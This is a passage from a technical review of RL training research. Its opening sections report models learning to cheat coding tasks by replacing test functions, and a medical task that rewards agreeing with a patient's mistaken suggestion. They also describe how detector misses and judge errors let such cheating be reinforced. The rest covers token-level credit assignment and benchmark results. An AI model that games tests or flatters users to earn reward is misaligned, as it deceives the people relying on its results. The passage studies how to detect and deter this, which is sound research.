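The rule is a good description of the failed run with 10 percent of labels flipped. Around step 50, the detector missed a few cheats, and cheating began to earn more reward than the average response. By about step 100, a fifth of the responses were cheats, and the cheats' average reward had settled near the predicted 0.8. The researchers estimate that a penalty of 4 would have lowered it to −0.1.

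The model didn't learn to cheat in the other two runs with that detector, although the incentive was the same. The difference was probably due to chance, because training can reinforce cheating only after the detector misses a cheat. At the starting rate of 0.09 percent, a cheat or an attempt appears about once every four steps, so a detector with 90 percent recall would miss one about every 43 steps.

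The rule doesn't explain the results with 30 percent of labels flipped. According to the rule, cheating should have increased the reward on far more problems, and the detector should have missed three times as many cheats, yet no penalty run ended with more than 20 percent cheating. This could easily be luck, since if each of the three runs had a 50 percent chance of failing, all three would still succeed one time in eight. In the larger study, detectors with fewer random errors did lead to less cheating, as the rule predicts.

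The probe's results are harder to explain. It was right only 80 percent of the time, but its penalty runs ended with no cheating, whereas the 90-percent-accurate detector averaged 15 percent. Accuracy is misleading here because each of the probe's penalty runs contained at most three cheats among about 51,000 responses, so nearly all of its errors were false alarms, at a rate of about 20 percent. Even if the probe caught every cheat, $r-f$ would be about 0.8, the same as for the detector with 10 percent of labels flipped, so the rule would predict equal incentives.

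High recall may explain the difference. If the probe caught every early cheat, no cheat ever earned the task reward, so training never reinforced cheating. The researchers suggest that the probe may have detected precursors of cheating. Most of its flags can't have been for attempts to replace the tests, because each run had at most ten of those and thousands of false alarms. The gap between the detectors also comes from a single failed run, with only three runs for each detector.

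The judge also did better than the rule predicts. It caught about 85 to 95 percent of cheats but was right only about half the time overall. If cheats were rare in its penalty runs, it must have flagged about half of the honest responses, so $r-f$ was roughly 0.35 to 0.45. The rule would then require a penalty two to three times the task reward, but a penalty equal to the task reward kept cheating below 20 percent in all three runs.

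The larger study used new detectors, including a probe trained on general examples of deception. The table uses their error rates on held-out coding problems before training.

| Detector | Recall | False-alarm rate | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, strict threshold | 13% | 0.8% | 8.2 |
| Probe, standard threshold | 51% | 9.6% | 2.4 |
| Probe, lenient threshold | 88% | 39.7% | 2.1 |
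| Judge: Qwen3 235B | 67% | 3.5% | 1.6 |
| Judge: GLM 5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai | 67% | 4.2% | 1.6 |

These results fit the rule better. With a penalty equal to the task reward, most runs with the standard probe or the Qwen3 judge still learned to cheat. Small penalties and low-recall detectors did nothing to stop it, but raising either the penalty or the recall helped.

But larger penalties can also disrupt training. When Wong and colleagues made the penalty proportional to the probe's score, with a maximum of twice the task reward, 40 percent of the runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers. With that maximum, the average penalty was almost as large as the reward for a correct solution.

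The two judges in the table have almost the same error rates, so the rule can't be used to choose between them. Yet models trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge cheated less and solved 19.4 percent of new problems, compared with 12.7 percent for models trained with Qwen3 235B. Training can reduce a detector's accuracy, and it did so less for the more capable judges.

Consistent with the rule, runs were less likely to learn to cheat on easier problems. Without a detector, all ten runs learned to cheat on problems that the model initially solved 20 percent of the time, but only six of ten did on an easier set with a starting rate of 49 percent. In those six runs, cheating became dominant about 70 steps later on average than on the harder set. Honest attempts earn more on easier problems, so cheating adds less reward.

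Wong and colleagues also built a medical task in which a wrong answer earned 0.5 points if it agreed with the patient's own mistaken suggestion. Their basic probe caught 18 percent of these responses and flagged 10 percent of the others. With a penalty of 1, the rule gives a deterrent of only 0.08 points, compared with a gain of 0.5. As that predicts, the probe made no difference. Once the team used a stronger judge, a more lenient threshold and easier questions, the judge reduced this behaviour to the level of a model trained without the loophole, with no loss of performance.

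### What false alarms do to honest code

*Steering RL Training* offers an explanation for the loss of coding accuracy. GRPO applies a penalty to the whole response, so a false alarm makes every token of an innocent solution less likely, including the good ones. This fits the finding that less accurate detectors led to worse coding. It also fits the finding that removing flagged responses worked better than penalizing them, since removal only discards an innocent response.

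The detectors with flipped labels, however, raise false alarms at random, so the alarms fall equally often on every kind of honest code. The pushes cancel on average, as in the example of the forbidden phrase, so the false alarms add noise without teaching the model to avoid any particular kind of code.

Under group normalisation, the noise from false alarms weakens the signal. If the model solves 20 percent of the problems and never cheats, the variance of the correctness reward is $3^2\times0.2\times0.8=1.44$, and false alarms add $3^2\times f(1-f)$.

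| Labels flipped | Variance from correctness | Variance from false alarms | Gap in advantage between right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.44 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 1.44 | 0.81 | 2.0 |
| 30% | 1.44 | 1.89 | 1.6 |

With 30 percent of labels flipped, false alarms cause more variation in reward than correctness does. Dividing by the larger standard deviation shrinks the gap between right and wrong answers by about a third. If flagged responses were removed instead, the gap would stay at about 2.5 and the update would use fewer responses. Normalisation alone could therefore account for some of the lost accuracy and some of the advantage of removing them.

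The researchers' explanation is more convincing for the probe and the judge, because the false alarms from both depend on what the response contains. If a judge often flags a harmless way of writing code, training will discourage that style.

A direct test would apply the penalty only to the tokens that define the replacement test function, which are easy to locate in this task. A false alarm on a response that doesn't replace the test function would then carry no penalty. If coding accuracy recovered, the penalty on the rest of the response must have caused the drop. The researchers propose token-level detectors as future work but didn't test a token-level penalty, so their results can't separate the effect of penalizing the wrong tokens from the effect of normalization.

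### Validating a safety judge used as a reward

A developer can measure a detector's recall and false-alarm rate before training, but the incentive to cheat depends on their values during training. Lee and colleagues propose a four-stage protocol that covers both periods. They applied it to Jev, the commercial safety judge from their experiments on graded and rounded harm probabilities. The protocol focuses on harmful responses that the judge rates as safe with high confidence.

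| Stage | What the developer does | Result for Jev |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Fix the judge's question, then choose the lowest confidence threshold at which its confident verdicts are at least 95% accurate on 100 labelled examples | Threshold of 0.93 |
| Offline checks | Find out which way the judge errs on responses labelled by people | All of its confident errors were missed harm |
| Trial training | Compare the amount of confidently passed harm early and late in training: accept a significant fall, reject a significant rise, and otherwise go to the audit | With the probability as the reward, 7 of 11 runs passed and 4 went to the audit; both runs with rounded scores failed |
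| Human audit | Have people label responses from the last 50 steps | People judged 13.3% of the suspected misses harmful |

The trial stage uses a second safety model to measure how many harmful responses the judge confidently passes, as a percentage of all responses to harmful prompts. This percentage can fall even when the judge confidently passes a larger share of the harmful responses, as happened in the first two runs below. All four runs trained Llama-3.1-8B with the same settings. Each pair of figures compares the first 50 steps with the second half of training.

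| Reward | Responses that were harmful | Share of harmful responses confidently passed | Amount confidently passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, run 1 | 10.3% → 3.0% | 14.3% → 18.1% | 1.48% → 0.54% |
| Probability, run 2 | 13.9% → 4.0% | 12.5% → 32.1% | 1.74% → 1.30% |
| Rounded to 0 or 1, run 1 | 17.1% → 16.5% | 14.1% → 23.9% | 2.41% → 3.93% |
| Rounded to 0 or 1, run 2 | 19.5% → 12.4% | 10.3% → 30.2% | 2.00% → 3.74% |

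The share rose in all four runs. When the reward was the probability, the amount still fell because harmful responses became much rarer. When the reward was a rounded score, harmful responses declined less and the amount rose.

On HarmBench, a standard benchmark of harmful requests, the untrained model complied 28.7 percent of the time, while the models trained on rounded scores complied about 16 to 17 percent of the time. A developer who looked only at that improvement would have missed this failure and accepted the reward that the protocol rejects.

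Rounding also wasted more of the training data. With rounded scores, 92 percent of the groups for harmful prompts produced no update, because all eight responses got the same score. With unrounded probabilities, the figure was 70 to 75 percent.

Two human annotators audited 200 responses from two further runs that used the probability as the reward. The sample included 60 responses that Jev had confidently passed but the second safety model had flagged. The annotators judged only 13.3 percent of these 60 harmful, so the second model had overstated missed harm seven- to ninefold. They often disagreed, with an agreement score of 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across the whole audit, they identified ten harmful responses that Jev had confidently passed. The strongest judge models that Lee and colleagues tried caught only one of the ten, so a developer can't rely on a better judge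 to replace the human audit.

When the judge gets a version update, the protocol requires the developer to repeat the offline checks, confirm that the old threshold still works, and repeat the trial stage on runs that use the new version. A different judge has to go through all four stages. Re-scoring 4,324 labelled responses with a new version of Jev cost 14 cents. The two versions agreed on more than 98 percent of the verdicts, and the new one had 29 confident misses, compared with 30 for the old one.

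Every stage of the protocol measures only harm, so passing it doesn't show that the trained model is useful. Models trained on Jev's probability alone beat the untrained Llama model in 23 and 34 percent of comparisons on ordinary instructions. Adding a helpfulness score on harmless prompts raised these win rates to 59 and 53 percent, and compliance on HarmBench ended at 1.7 and 3.3 percent.

The criteria need further testing. Lee and colleagues fixed only the threshold rule in advance and drew the others from the runs they report. The choice of second safety model can also change the verdict. When they replaced Jev with WildGuard, an open safety classifier, the amount of passed harm did not change significantly according to their main reference model, but it doubled in one run, from 0.95 to 2.01 percent, according to another. They therefore recommend using two reference models and sending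 a run to the audit if the second shows a significant rise.

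## Assigning each instruction's reward to the words it concerns

Wong and colleagues left token-level detectors for future work. Other researchers have tested token-level rewards on prompts with several requirements, where it is often obvious which words meet which requirement.

Suppose a user asks for a short description of a walking route. The description must have a title in double angle brackets, include the word "river", and end with "See you on the trail." A program can check each of these three requirements. The designer can give either one point for each requirement met or a single point for meeting all three.

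| Response | Title | Keyword | Closing phrase | Advantage, one point each | Advantage, all or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | +1.34 | +1.73 |
| B | Yes | Yes | No | +0.45 | −0.58 |
| C | No | No | Yes | −0.45 | −0.58 |
| D | No | No | No | −1.34 | −0.58 |

When each instruction is worth one point, training encourages B's wrong ending along with its title, and discourages C's correct closing phrase. The all-or-nothing reward no longer encourages B's ending, but it penalizes B's title and keyword as strongly as anything in D.

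*CoCA* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows that the advantage of a summed reward splits exactly into one share per requirement. A share is positive if the response did better than the group on that requirement and negative if it did worse. In this example, half of the responses meet each requirement, so a share is +0.45 for a requirement met and −0.45 for one missed. B meets two and misses one, so its overall advantage is 0.45 + 0.45 − 0.45 = 0.45. In the paper's training runs on medical and scientific questions, about half of the responses had an overall advantage with the opposite sign to at least one requirement's share.

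The rewards applied to the wrong words partly cancel out. The closing phrase gets +1.34 in A and −0.45 in C, for a total of +0.89. If it received only its own share, it would get +0.45 in each, which also totals +0.89. The totals match because the title and keyword appear equally often with and without the closing phrase. In most small groups they don't, so the phrase is partly rewarded or penalized for the title and keyword.

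### Fine-grained human feedback

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, had people locate errors instead of only choosing the better of two answers. They reasoned that overall comparisons of long answers are unreliable because the answers often contain different mixtures of faults. For questions that need a paragraph-length answer, annotators marked irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent passages and false or unverifiable statements, and noted missing information.

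The researchers trained a separate reward model for each category and used all three in PPO. They applied the relevance score after each part of a sentence, the factual score after each sentence, and the completeness score at the end of the response. Human evaluators found fewer errors in the resulting answers than in those of a model trained on overall preferences.

That comparison changed both the kind of feedback and its position. The same paper's experiment on toxic language isolates the effect of position better. An existing classifier, Perspective, scored the text after every sentence, and each sentence's reward was the change in the score. As with the telescoping bonus, the intermediate scores cancel in the total, so only the placement of the reward differed. The model became less toxic than one trained with a single score at the end, and it needed fewer training steps.

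### Rubrics to Tokens

Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) automated the marking in *Rubrics to Tokens* by training a second model, the discriminator. Given a requirement and a response, it estimates the probability that each token in the response is relevant to the requirement.

The discriminator needed examples of failure as well as success. The researchers got these by having one language model edit a good response just enough to break a requirement, and by having another answer a prompt from which they had deleted a requirement. A strong language model then marked the relevant text in 62,714 examples according to these rules:

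| Requirement | Tokens marked if the response meets it | Tokens marked if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns the whole response, such as tone or length | All | All |
| Something must appear, such as a title | The words that meet it | None |
| Something must not appear | None | The offending words |

During reinforcement learning, token $t$ gets a reward $r_{k,t}$ for requirement $k$. This is its estimated relevance, with a plus sign if the response meets the requirement and a minus sign if it doesn't. The program normalises these rewards over the tokens of that one response, averages them over the $K$ requirements, and adds half the result to the ordinary advantage:

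$$A_t=A_{\text{response}}+\frac{0.5}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{r_{k,t}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}.$$

For the walking route, suppose that the responses have 200 tokens each, the title takes eight tokens, the keyword one and the closing phrase six. With a perfect discriminator and one point per requirement, B and C get these advantages:

| Part of the response | Whole-response advantage | With the token-level term |
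|---|---|---|
| B: title | +0.45 | +1.25 |
| B: keyword | +0.45 | +2.76 |
| B: everything else, including the wrong ending | +0.45 | +0.40 |
| C: closing phrase | −0.45 | +0.50 |
| C: everything else | −0.45 | −0.48 |

C's correct closing phrase now gets a positive push. B's wrong ending still gets one too, because the discriminator marks nothing when required words are missing. The keyword gets a larger push than the title only because it is shorter. If a share $m$ of the tokens is relevant, each relevant token gets $\sqrt{(1-m)/m}$ before averaging.

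For a requirement about tone, every token should be equally relevant, so the token-level term should be zero. The term is zero only if the discriminator's estimates are exactly equal. After normalisation, estimates that vary between 0.97 and 0.98 could produce values near ±1 unless the software prevents this.

Xu and colleagues normalise token-level rewards within each response. These rewards vary by response, token and requirement, so the designer has to decide which of them share a mean and standard deviation, which Xu and colleagues call the group partitioning problem. Pooling the tokens of all responses to a prompt gives long responses too much influence. If one response has 100 tokens and another has 900, the longer one supplies 90 percent of the tokens being averaged, and the shorter one's advantages depend mostly on text it doesn't contain. Normalising within each response did better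 than pooling in 20 of 21 comparisons.

The drawback is that the token-level term no longer compares responses with each other. A title earns extra credit even when every response has one. Only the whole-response advantage distinguishes good responses from bad ones, so the researchers kept it at full weight. Of the weights they tried for the token-level term, 0.5 worked best, and performance gradually declined at higher weights.

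### Benchmarks, ablations and cost

The table shows the share of prompts for which a model met every requirement. IFEval and IFBench use requirements that a program can check, and IFBench uses kinds that models are unlikely to have been trained on. AdvancedIF uses checklists written by people. Both kinds of training used the all-or-nothing reward.

| Model | Training | IFEval | IFBench | MulDimIF | AdvancedIF |
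|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | None | 83.4% | 31.0% | 56.1% | 44.3% |
| | Whole-response | 83.0% | 33.0% | 74.3% | 47.3% |
| | Rubrics to Tokens | 85.2% | 34.7% | 76.8% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 69.7% | 25.9% | 51.1% | 29.5% |
| | Whole-response | 79.7% | 32.0% | 69.4% | 32.1% |
| | Rubrics to Tokens | 82.3% | 32.3% | 71.8% | 32.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 70.6% | 21.8% | 35.4% | 33.4% |
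| | Whole-response | 76.2% | 24.2% | 66.8% | 35.3% |
| | Rubrics to Tokens | 79.5% | 26.2% | 68.6% | 38.0% |

Xu and colleagues report an average gain on this measure of 1.8 points with the all-or-nothing reward and 3.2 points when the reward was the share of requirements met, or 2.5 points overall. The 3.2-point average falls to 2.4 without Llama, whose whole-response run became unstable with that reward. The gains are consistent in direction, but several are under half a point, and the researchers do not report how much results vary across repeated training runs.

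They also varied where the relevance estimates came from, using Qwen3 4B. These are averages over the four benchmarks:

| Source of the token relevance | Average |
|---|---|
| Model before training | 53.7% |
| Random numbers | 52.9% |
| None (whole-response training) | 59.4% |
| Discriminator trained on simpler labels | 59.3% |
| Discriminator trained on the full labels | 61.0% |

For the simpler labels, the annotating model picked out the most relevant passages without using the rules in the earlier table. The discriminator trained on these labels brought no overall benefit, so the gain depended on careful labelling. Assigning relevance at random removed all the benefit of training.

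Running the discriminator increased the computing time of reinforcement learning by 8.5 percent, from 1,393 to 1,511 GPU-hours over 500 steps. These figures don't include labelling the examples or training the discriminator.

### CoRT: rescoring without the criteria

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *CoRT*, get token weights from the policy itself. After the policy has written a response, the program computes the probability of each of its tokens twice, once with the list of criteria in the prompt and once without it. The difference for token $t$ is

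$$d_t=\log\pi(y_t\mid\text{prompt with criteria},\,y_{<t})-\log\pi(y_t\mid\text{prompt without criteria},\,y_{<t}).$$

If the policy gives the first word of "See you on the trail" a probability of 0.9 with the instruction and 0.001 without it, the difference in log-probability is 6.8. For an ordinary word with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.28, the difference is 0.07. CoRT converts these differences into bounded positive weights, normalises them within the response, and multiplies the response's advantage by them. This requires one extra scoring pass, but no discriminator, token labels or additional generated text.

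*CoRT* reports that the method beat whole-response training in the vast majority of matched comparisons, by an average of 4.4 points, across several models and ways of scoring the criteria. The method was also competitive with those that train a model to find the relevant tokens.

The weights can't change the sign of the advantage, though, so B's wrong ending is still reinforced, however small its weight. If the same weights apply to negative advantages, C's closing phrase is penalized more, because it depends heavily on the instructions. With a weight of 3, the phrase would get −1.34 instead of −0.45, although it is the only thing C got right.

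### Two reruns of CoRT

Two other teams later ran CoRT as a baseline for their own methods, and neither found a gain near 4.4 points. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on instruction following, and Zhu and colleagues tested it on medical and scientific questions.

| Rerun | Model | Whole-response GRPO | CoRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Qwen3 4B | 61.12 ± 0.34 | 60.84 ± 0.78 |
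| Instruction following | Qwen2.5 7B | 56.54 ± 0.62 | 56.36 ± 0.55 |
| Medicine and science | Qwen3 8B | 60.3 | 60.7 |

(The figures after ± are standard deviations over five training runs.)

The two deficits in instruction following are too small to show that CoRT does harm. With five runs each, rough 95 percent intervals for its effect are −1.2 to +0.7 points on Qwen3 and −1.0 to +0.7 on Qwen2.5, both far below 4.4. In medicine and science, CoRT was ahead on six of seven benchmarks, by 1.1 points on average, but was 3.9 points behind on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

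Differences in set-up may explain some of the disagreement. Zhai and colleagues trained for 300 steps on 6,998 prompts, using only requirements that a program can check, and they summed the points for each requirement. The original experiments used more than one scoring method, and Llama's instability in the Rubrics to Tokens experiments shows how much the scoring rule can affect the whole-response result. The outside teams may also have tuned CoRT less carefully than its developers did.

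Whole-response baselines also vary between teams. Xu et al. and Zhai et al. trained the same two models on data from the same collection and sampled test answers with the same settings. In the table, the reward is the share or number of requirements met.

| Training | Qwen3 4B, IFEval | Qwen3 4B, IFBench | Qwen2.5 7B, IFEval | Qwen2.5 7B, IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu: whole-response | 84.3% | 32.3% | 78.6% | 28.2% |
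| Xu: Rubrics to Tokens | 85.0% | 34.0% | 81.2% | 32.3% |
| Zhai: whole-response | 85.4% | 35.7% | 81.7% | 35.9% |
| Zhai: CoRT | 85.4% | 34.7% | 81.3% | 35.7% |

Zhai and colleagues' ordinary GRPO scored higher on both benchmarks than Xu and colleagues' token-level method. On MulDimIF, however, Xu and colleagues' whole-response runs scored 11 to 12 points higher than Zhai and colleagues'. Differences in data and training settings can therefore change scores by more than the gains reported for either token-level method, and a 4.4-point gain over one baseline may not hold against another.

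### Can rescoring find the right words?

The reruns might have failed because changes in probability are a poor measure of relevance. To check this, Zhai and colleagues took 192 responses from Qwen2.5 7B, deleted one requirement at a time from the prompt, and measured how much the policy's full next-token distribution changed at each position.

| Requirement the response met | Share of tokens that the checker reads | Share of the total change that falls on them |
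|---|---|---|
| Closing phrase | 4.4% | 39.6% |
| Title | 3.2% | 24.5% |
| Keyword | 2.7% | 8.6% |

Rescoring found the closing phrase and title fairly well and the keyword less well, perhaps because a request for the word "river" also affects the sentences leading up to it. But CoRT removes all the criteria at once, so its weights can't show which words belong to which requirement.

Zhu and colleagues' method, which gives each criterion its own share of the advantage and its own token weights, averaged 64.5 percent. When they averaged the weights over criteria and applied them to the overall advantage, as CoRT does in effect, the result fell to 61.7 percent, not far above the 60.3 percent from whole-response training. Shuffling the weights among the tokens lowered it to 53.1 percent.

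The measure of change also matters. When Zhu and colleagues replaced theirs with the change in log-probability of the chosen token, which CoRT uses, their method scored only 54.2. Their formula weights tokens by raising $e$ to as much as five times the change. Their usual measure can't exceed 0.69, so one token can get at most 32 times the weight of another, but a log-probability change of 6.8 would give one token nearly all the credit. CoRT's limits on its weights prevent this, so the result is evidence against unbounded weights more than against CoRT.

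In mathematics, a large change in a token's score may even be a reason to give it less credit. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* rescored solutions after giving the model information about the outcome, and found that large changes often fell on wording that could easily have been different. Giving these tokens less credit improved on ordinary GRPO. An instruction to end with a particular phrase requires that exact wording, but a step in a proof can be written in many ways.

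### Tone, length and missing content

Some requirements don't correspond to particular words. A friendly tone may come from the whole response, and every token adds to the response's length. Wu and colleagues scored completeness only at the end of the response. Xu and colleagues' labels don't cover such requirements, which are left to the whole-response advantage. Zhai and colleagues recommend spreading a length reward evenly, because length has no reference answer or error message that could be removed to reveal which tokens are responsible.

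*V-Rubrics* (2026), a method for models that read images, has a judge quote the sentence that earned credit for a criterion. The program then applies the credit to every token up to the end of that sentence. If the program can't find the sentence in the response, it uses a similar fallback and applies the credit to the whole response. Including the earlier text avoids the bias from rewarding or penalizing only the flagged words.

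Missing content has no words to mark, but the omission may still be traceable to a particular point in the response. When a response lacked required quotation marks, Zhai and colleagues found that deleting the requirement changed the policy's predictions at the first token, where the opening mark should have been. By the same reasoning, a missing title belongs at the first token, and a missing closing phrase belongs where the response stopped without it. Penalizing the choices made at those points would correct B's wrong ending, which Rubrics to Tokens reinforces. A missing keyword such as "river" is harder to place because it could have gone into almost any sentence.

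### Different rules for praise and blame

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Image Question Dependence for Better VLM Test-time Reinforcement Learning*, redistribute praise but not blame. They train models to answer questions about images without access to the correct answers. The program rescores each response with the image blanked out and again with the question masked, and gives a higher weight $w_t$ to tokens that depend on both. The weights average 1 within a response, and token $t$ gets

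$$A_t=\begin{cases}w_tA, & A>0\\ A, & A\le0.\end{cases}$$

Their reason is that a good response may contain stock phrases that don't deserve as much credit as the answer, whereas every part of a bad response should be penalized. In the walking-route example, this rule would leave C's closing phrase at −0.45 instead of increasing its penalty. *Personalized Memory Rubrics* (2026) also adjusts token credit only in successful responses, so that a mistaken weight can make a reward too large but can't turn it into a penalty.

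*Enhancing Multimodal RLVR with Pairwise Token Contrast and Adaptive Trajectory Confidence* (2026) gives tokens that support the correct answer more of the reward in a good response and less of the penalty in a bad one. It limits the token weights to between 0.8 and 1.2 before normalisation.

If a word has no influence on the reward and appears equally often in responses with advantages of +1 and −1, its average push should be zero, but uneven rules can make it nonzero.

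| Rule | Weight in good responses | Weight in bad responses | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-response advantage | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Same weights for praise and blame | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Weights for praise only | 1.5 | 1 | +0.25 |
| More praise, less blame | 1.2 | 0.8 | +0.20 |

Both uneven rules make the word more likely even though it doesn't affect the reward. Under the praise-only rule, a word with a weight of 0.5 would get −0.25 and become less likely. The weights therefore act as a small extra reward for words that depend on the image and the question. He and colleagues want their model to write such words, so this side effect may help them. If the required keyword were "river", the same side effect would encourage the policy to repeat it after meeting the requirement.

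## Assigning format and correctness rewards to tokens in SQL queries and tool calls

CoRT hides all of a prompt's criteria at once, so it produces only one set of token weights for each response. MRTPO (Zhai and colleagues, October 2026) hides one checker's information at a time, so each reward gets its own weights. Credit for the format can then go mainly to the tags, and the penalty for a wrong result mainly to the query. Zhai and colleagues tested the method on database queries, tool calls and instructions with several requirements. In one experiment, they shuffled the weights within each response to measure how much of the benefit comes from giving credit to the right tokens.

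### One replay for each reward

In the database task, the model receives a question and a description of a database. It reasons inside one pair of tags and writes an SQL query inside another. Three checks each give 1 or 0: whether the response has the required format, whether the database can run the query, and whether the query returns the same result as a reference query. One training response had the right format and ran without errors, but used `>= 30` where the question required `> 30`. GDPO would give the wrong operator the same advantage as the tags.

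MRTPO starts from GDPO's separate advantages for each reward and redistributes them within the response:

1. For each reward $k$, the program writes down the information behind the check. The format block describes the required tags, the second block quotes the database's error message, and the third contains the reference query.
2. The program builds one prompt with all the blocks and, for each reward, another prompt that leaves out only that reward's block.
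3. The policy reads its own finished response after each prompt, without generating anything new. At every position, the program records the probabilities of all possible next tokens.
4. The program compares the probabilities with and without block $k$. A large difference at token $t$ means that the token is relevant to reward $k$.

Leaving out one block is better than adding one block to a bare prompt, because any added text would change the predictions somewhat. If the information is already in the prompt, such as an instruction to end on a certain phrase, the program deletes it.

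The relevance $q_{k,t}$, the weight $w_{k,t}$ and the new advantage $S_t$ are

$$q_{k,t}=\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{JS}\big(p_t^{\text{all}},\,p_t^{\setminus k}\big)}{\ln 2}},\qquad w_{k,t}=(1-\beta)+\beta\,\frac{q_{k,t}}{\bar q_k},\qquad S_t=\sum_k A_k\,w_{k,t}.$$

Here $p_t^{\text{all}}$ and $p_t^{\setminus k}$ are the two sets of probabilities. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average of their KL divergences from their midpoint. The relevance is 0 if the two sets are identical and 1 if they have no token in common. $\bar q_k$ is the average relevance over the response, so the weights for each reward average 1. Zhai and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.5, so half of each advantage is weighted by relevance and half is uniform across tokens. As in GDPO, a final step divides by the standard deviation over the batch.

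### A five-token example

Suppose the task is to find the names of all singers, and the policy outputs `SELECT age FROM singer` between two tags. The response passes the format check but fails the result check. If half the group passed each check, the advantages are +1 for format and −1 for the result. For simplicity, this example omits the check on whether the query runs and treats `FROM singer` as one token.

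The policy gives `age` a probability of 0.77 and `name` 0.23 without the reference query, and 0.10 and 0.90 with it. The divergence is 0.25, so the relevance of `age` to the result is $\sqrt{0.25/0.693}=0.60$. The other relevance scores below are invented.

| Token | Relevance to format | Weight | Relevance to result | Weight | GDPO advantage | MRTPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening tag | 0.40 | 1.5 | 0.05 | 0.625 | 0 | +0.875 |
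| `SELECT` | 0.05 | 0.625 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0 | −0.125 |
| `age` | 0.05 | 0.625 | 0.60 | 2.0 | 0 | −1.375 |
| `FROM singer` | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Closing tag | 0.40 | 1.5 | 0.05 | 0.625 | 0 | +0.875 |

The two advantages cancel under GDPO, so the response does not change the policy. MRTPO's advantages also sum to zero, but they make the tags more likely and the wrong column less likely.

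Two safeguards limit the redistribution. First, $\beta$ rises from 0 to its full value over the first 10 training steps. Second, the program scales the redistribution down if its root mean square over the whole batch exceeds that of the uniform advantages. If every response in a batch tied like this one, the uniform advantages would all be zero, so this cap would cancel the redistribution.

### Accuracy on SQL queries

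Zhai and colleagues trained two coding models from the Qwen2.5 family for 100 steps on 6,915 questions from Spider, a standard collection of SQL problems. The models generated eight responses to each question, and each training run was repeated with three random seeds. The table shows average accuracy over six tests, with standard deviations across runs.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B |
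|---|---|---|
| None | 53.88% | 69.28% |
| Self-distillation | 59.02 ± 0.49 | 71.49 ± 0.54 |
| GRPO on the summed reward | 65.37 ± 1.18 | 70.93 ± 0.32 |
| GDPO | 67.32 ± 1.66 | 71.55 ± 0.27 |
| GDPO with SAW | 65.92 ± 0.93 | 72.24 ± 0.35 |
| MRTPO | 68.60 ± 0.15 | 73.15 ± 0.19 |
| MRTPO with SAW | 68.96 ± 0.19 | 73.41 ± 0.35 |

MRTPO's lead over GDPO is convincing only for the larger model, where a rough 95 percent interval for the lead is 1.0 to 2.2 points. For the smaller model, the interval is wider, from −2.8 to +5.4 points, because GDPO's three runs varied more. GDPO also beat MRTPO by 0.9 points with the smaller model on BIRD, one of the six tests.

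The self-distillation row is for a method that trains the policy to match the predictions of a model that has seen a full solution, including the reasoning. MRTPO uses only the reference query, and only to assign rewards to tokens, yet it scored higher on every test with both models. SAW, which changes the balance between rewards during training, added at most 0.4 points to MRTPO's scores.

### Tool calls: faster learning, similar results

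For tool calling, Zhai and colleagues trained smaller Qwen2.5 models with a format reward and a correctness reward. They tested the models on a newer version of the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, which has separate scores for Non-Live and Live questions.

| Model | Questions | GRPO | GDPO | MRTPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Non-Live | 78.04 ± 0.84 | 79.30 ± 1.69 | 80.05 ± 1.00 |
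| | Live | 64.80 ± 0.55 | 67.05 ± 2.40 | 68.66 ± 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Non-Live | 81.81 ± 0.76 | 82.42 ± 0.50 | 82.55 ± 1.17 |
| | Live | 69.31 ± 0.11 | 68.86 ± 0.41 | 69.58 ± 0.66 |

(The paper lists five runs per method, although the 3B model's scores look like averages of three.)

MRTPO scores highest in every row, but its leads of 0.1 to 1.6 points over GDPO are too small to distinguish from variation between runs.

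The difference early in training was much larger. After 10 steps, the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with MRTPO used the required format on 97 percent of the test questions, compared with 2 percent for GDPO and 4 percent for GRPO. The gap at step 10 exaggerates MRTPO's lead, because the MRTPO model had just learned the format and the others were about to. The median run reached a format reward of 0.8 in training after 13 steps with MRTPO, 19 with GDPO and 34 with GRPO. MRTPO was therefore six steps ahead of GDPO in a 100-step run, even though its redistribution was only partly switched on for most of that time.

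This fits the toy model of the forbidden phrase, in which the missing position information added noise but didn't change the average update to the deciding token. A format check covers a few tags, and a policy can learn to write them from a noisy signal given enough training steps.

The SQL models also learned faster. The 7-billion-parameter model passed GDPO's final accuracy at step 60 of 100.

### Prompts with many instructions

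Assigning rewards to specific tokens should help most on prompts with several instructions, because GDPO gives each token the sum of all the rewards, including more unrelated ones as instructions are added. Zhai and colleagues trained on prompts with five to thirteen requirements, using five runs per method.

| Model | Method | IFBench | MulDimIF | Average of all scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | GDPO | 36.39 ± 1.59 | 62.88 ± 2.83 | 61.37 ± 0.77 |
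| | MRTPO | 38.76 ± 1.53 | 65.37 ± 1.33 | 62.54 ± 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GDPO | 35.70 ± 2.63 | 55.33 ± 1.58 | 56.67 ± 0.77 |
| | MRTPO | 38.87 ± 1.96 | 53.50 ± 1.72 | 57.36 ± 0.63 |

The average scores don't support Zhai and colleagues' conclusion that the method helps more as the number of rewards grows. They rose by 1.2 and 0.7 points here, less than the 1.3 and 1.6 points in the SQL experiment, which had only three rewards. Zhai and colleagues base their conclusion on IFBench, where the gains were 2.4 and 3.2 points. On MulDimIF, MRTPO made the Qwen2.5 model worse.

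### Where the replay puts the credit

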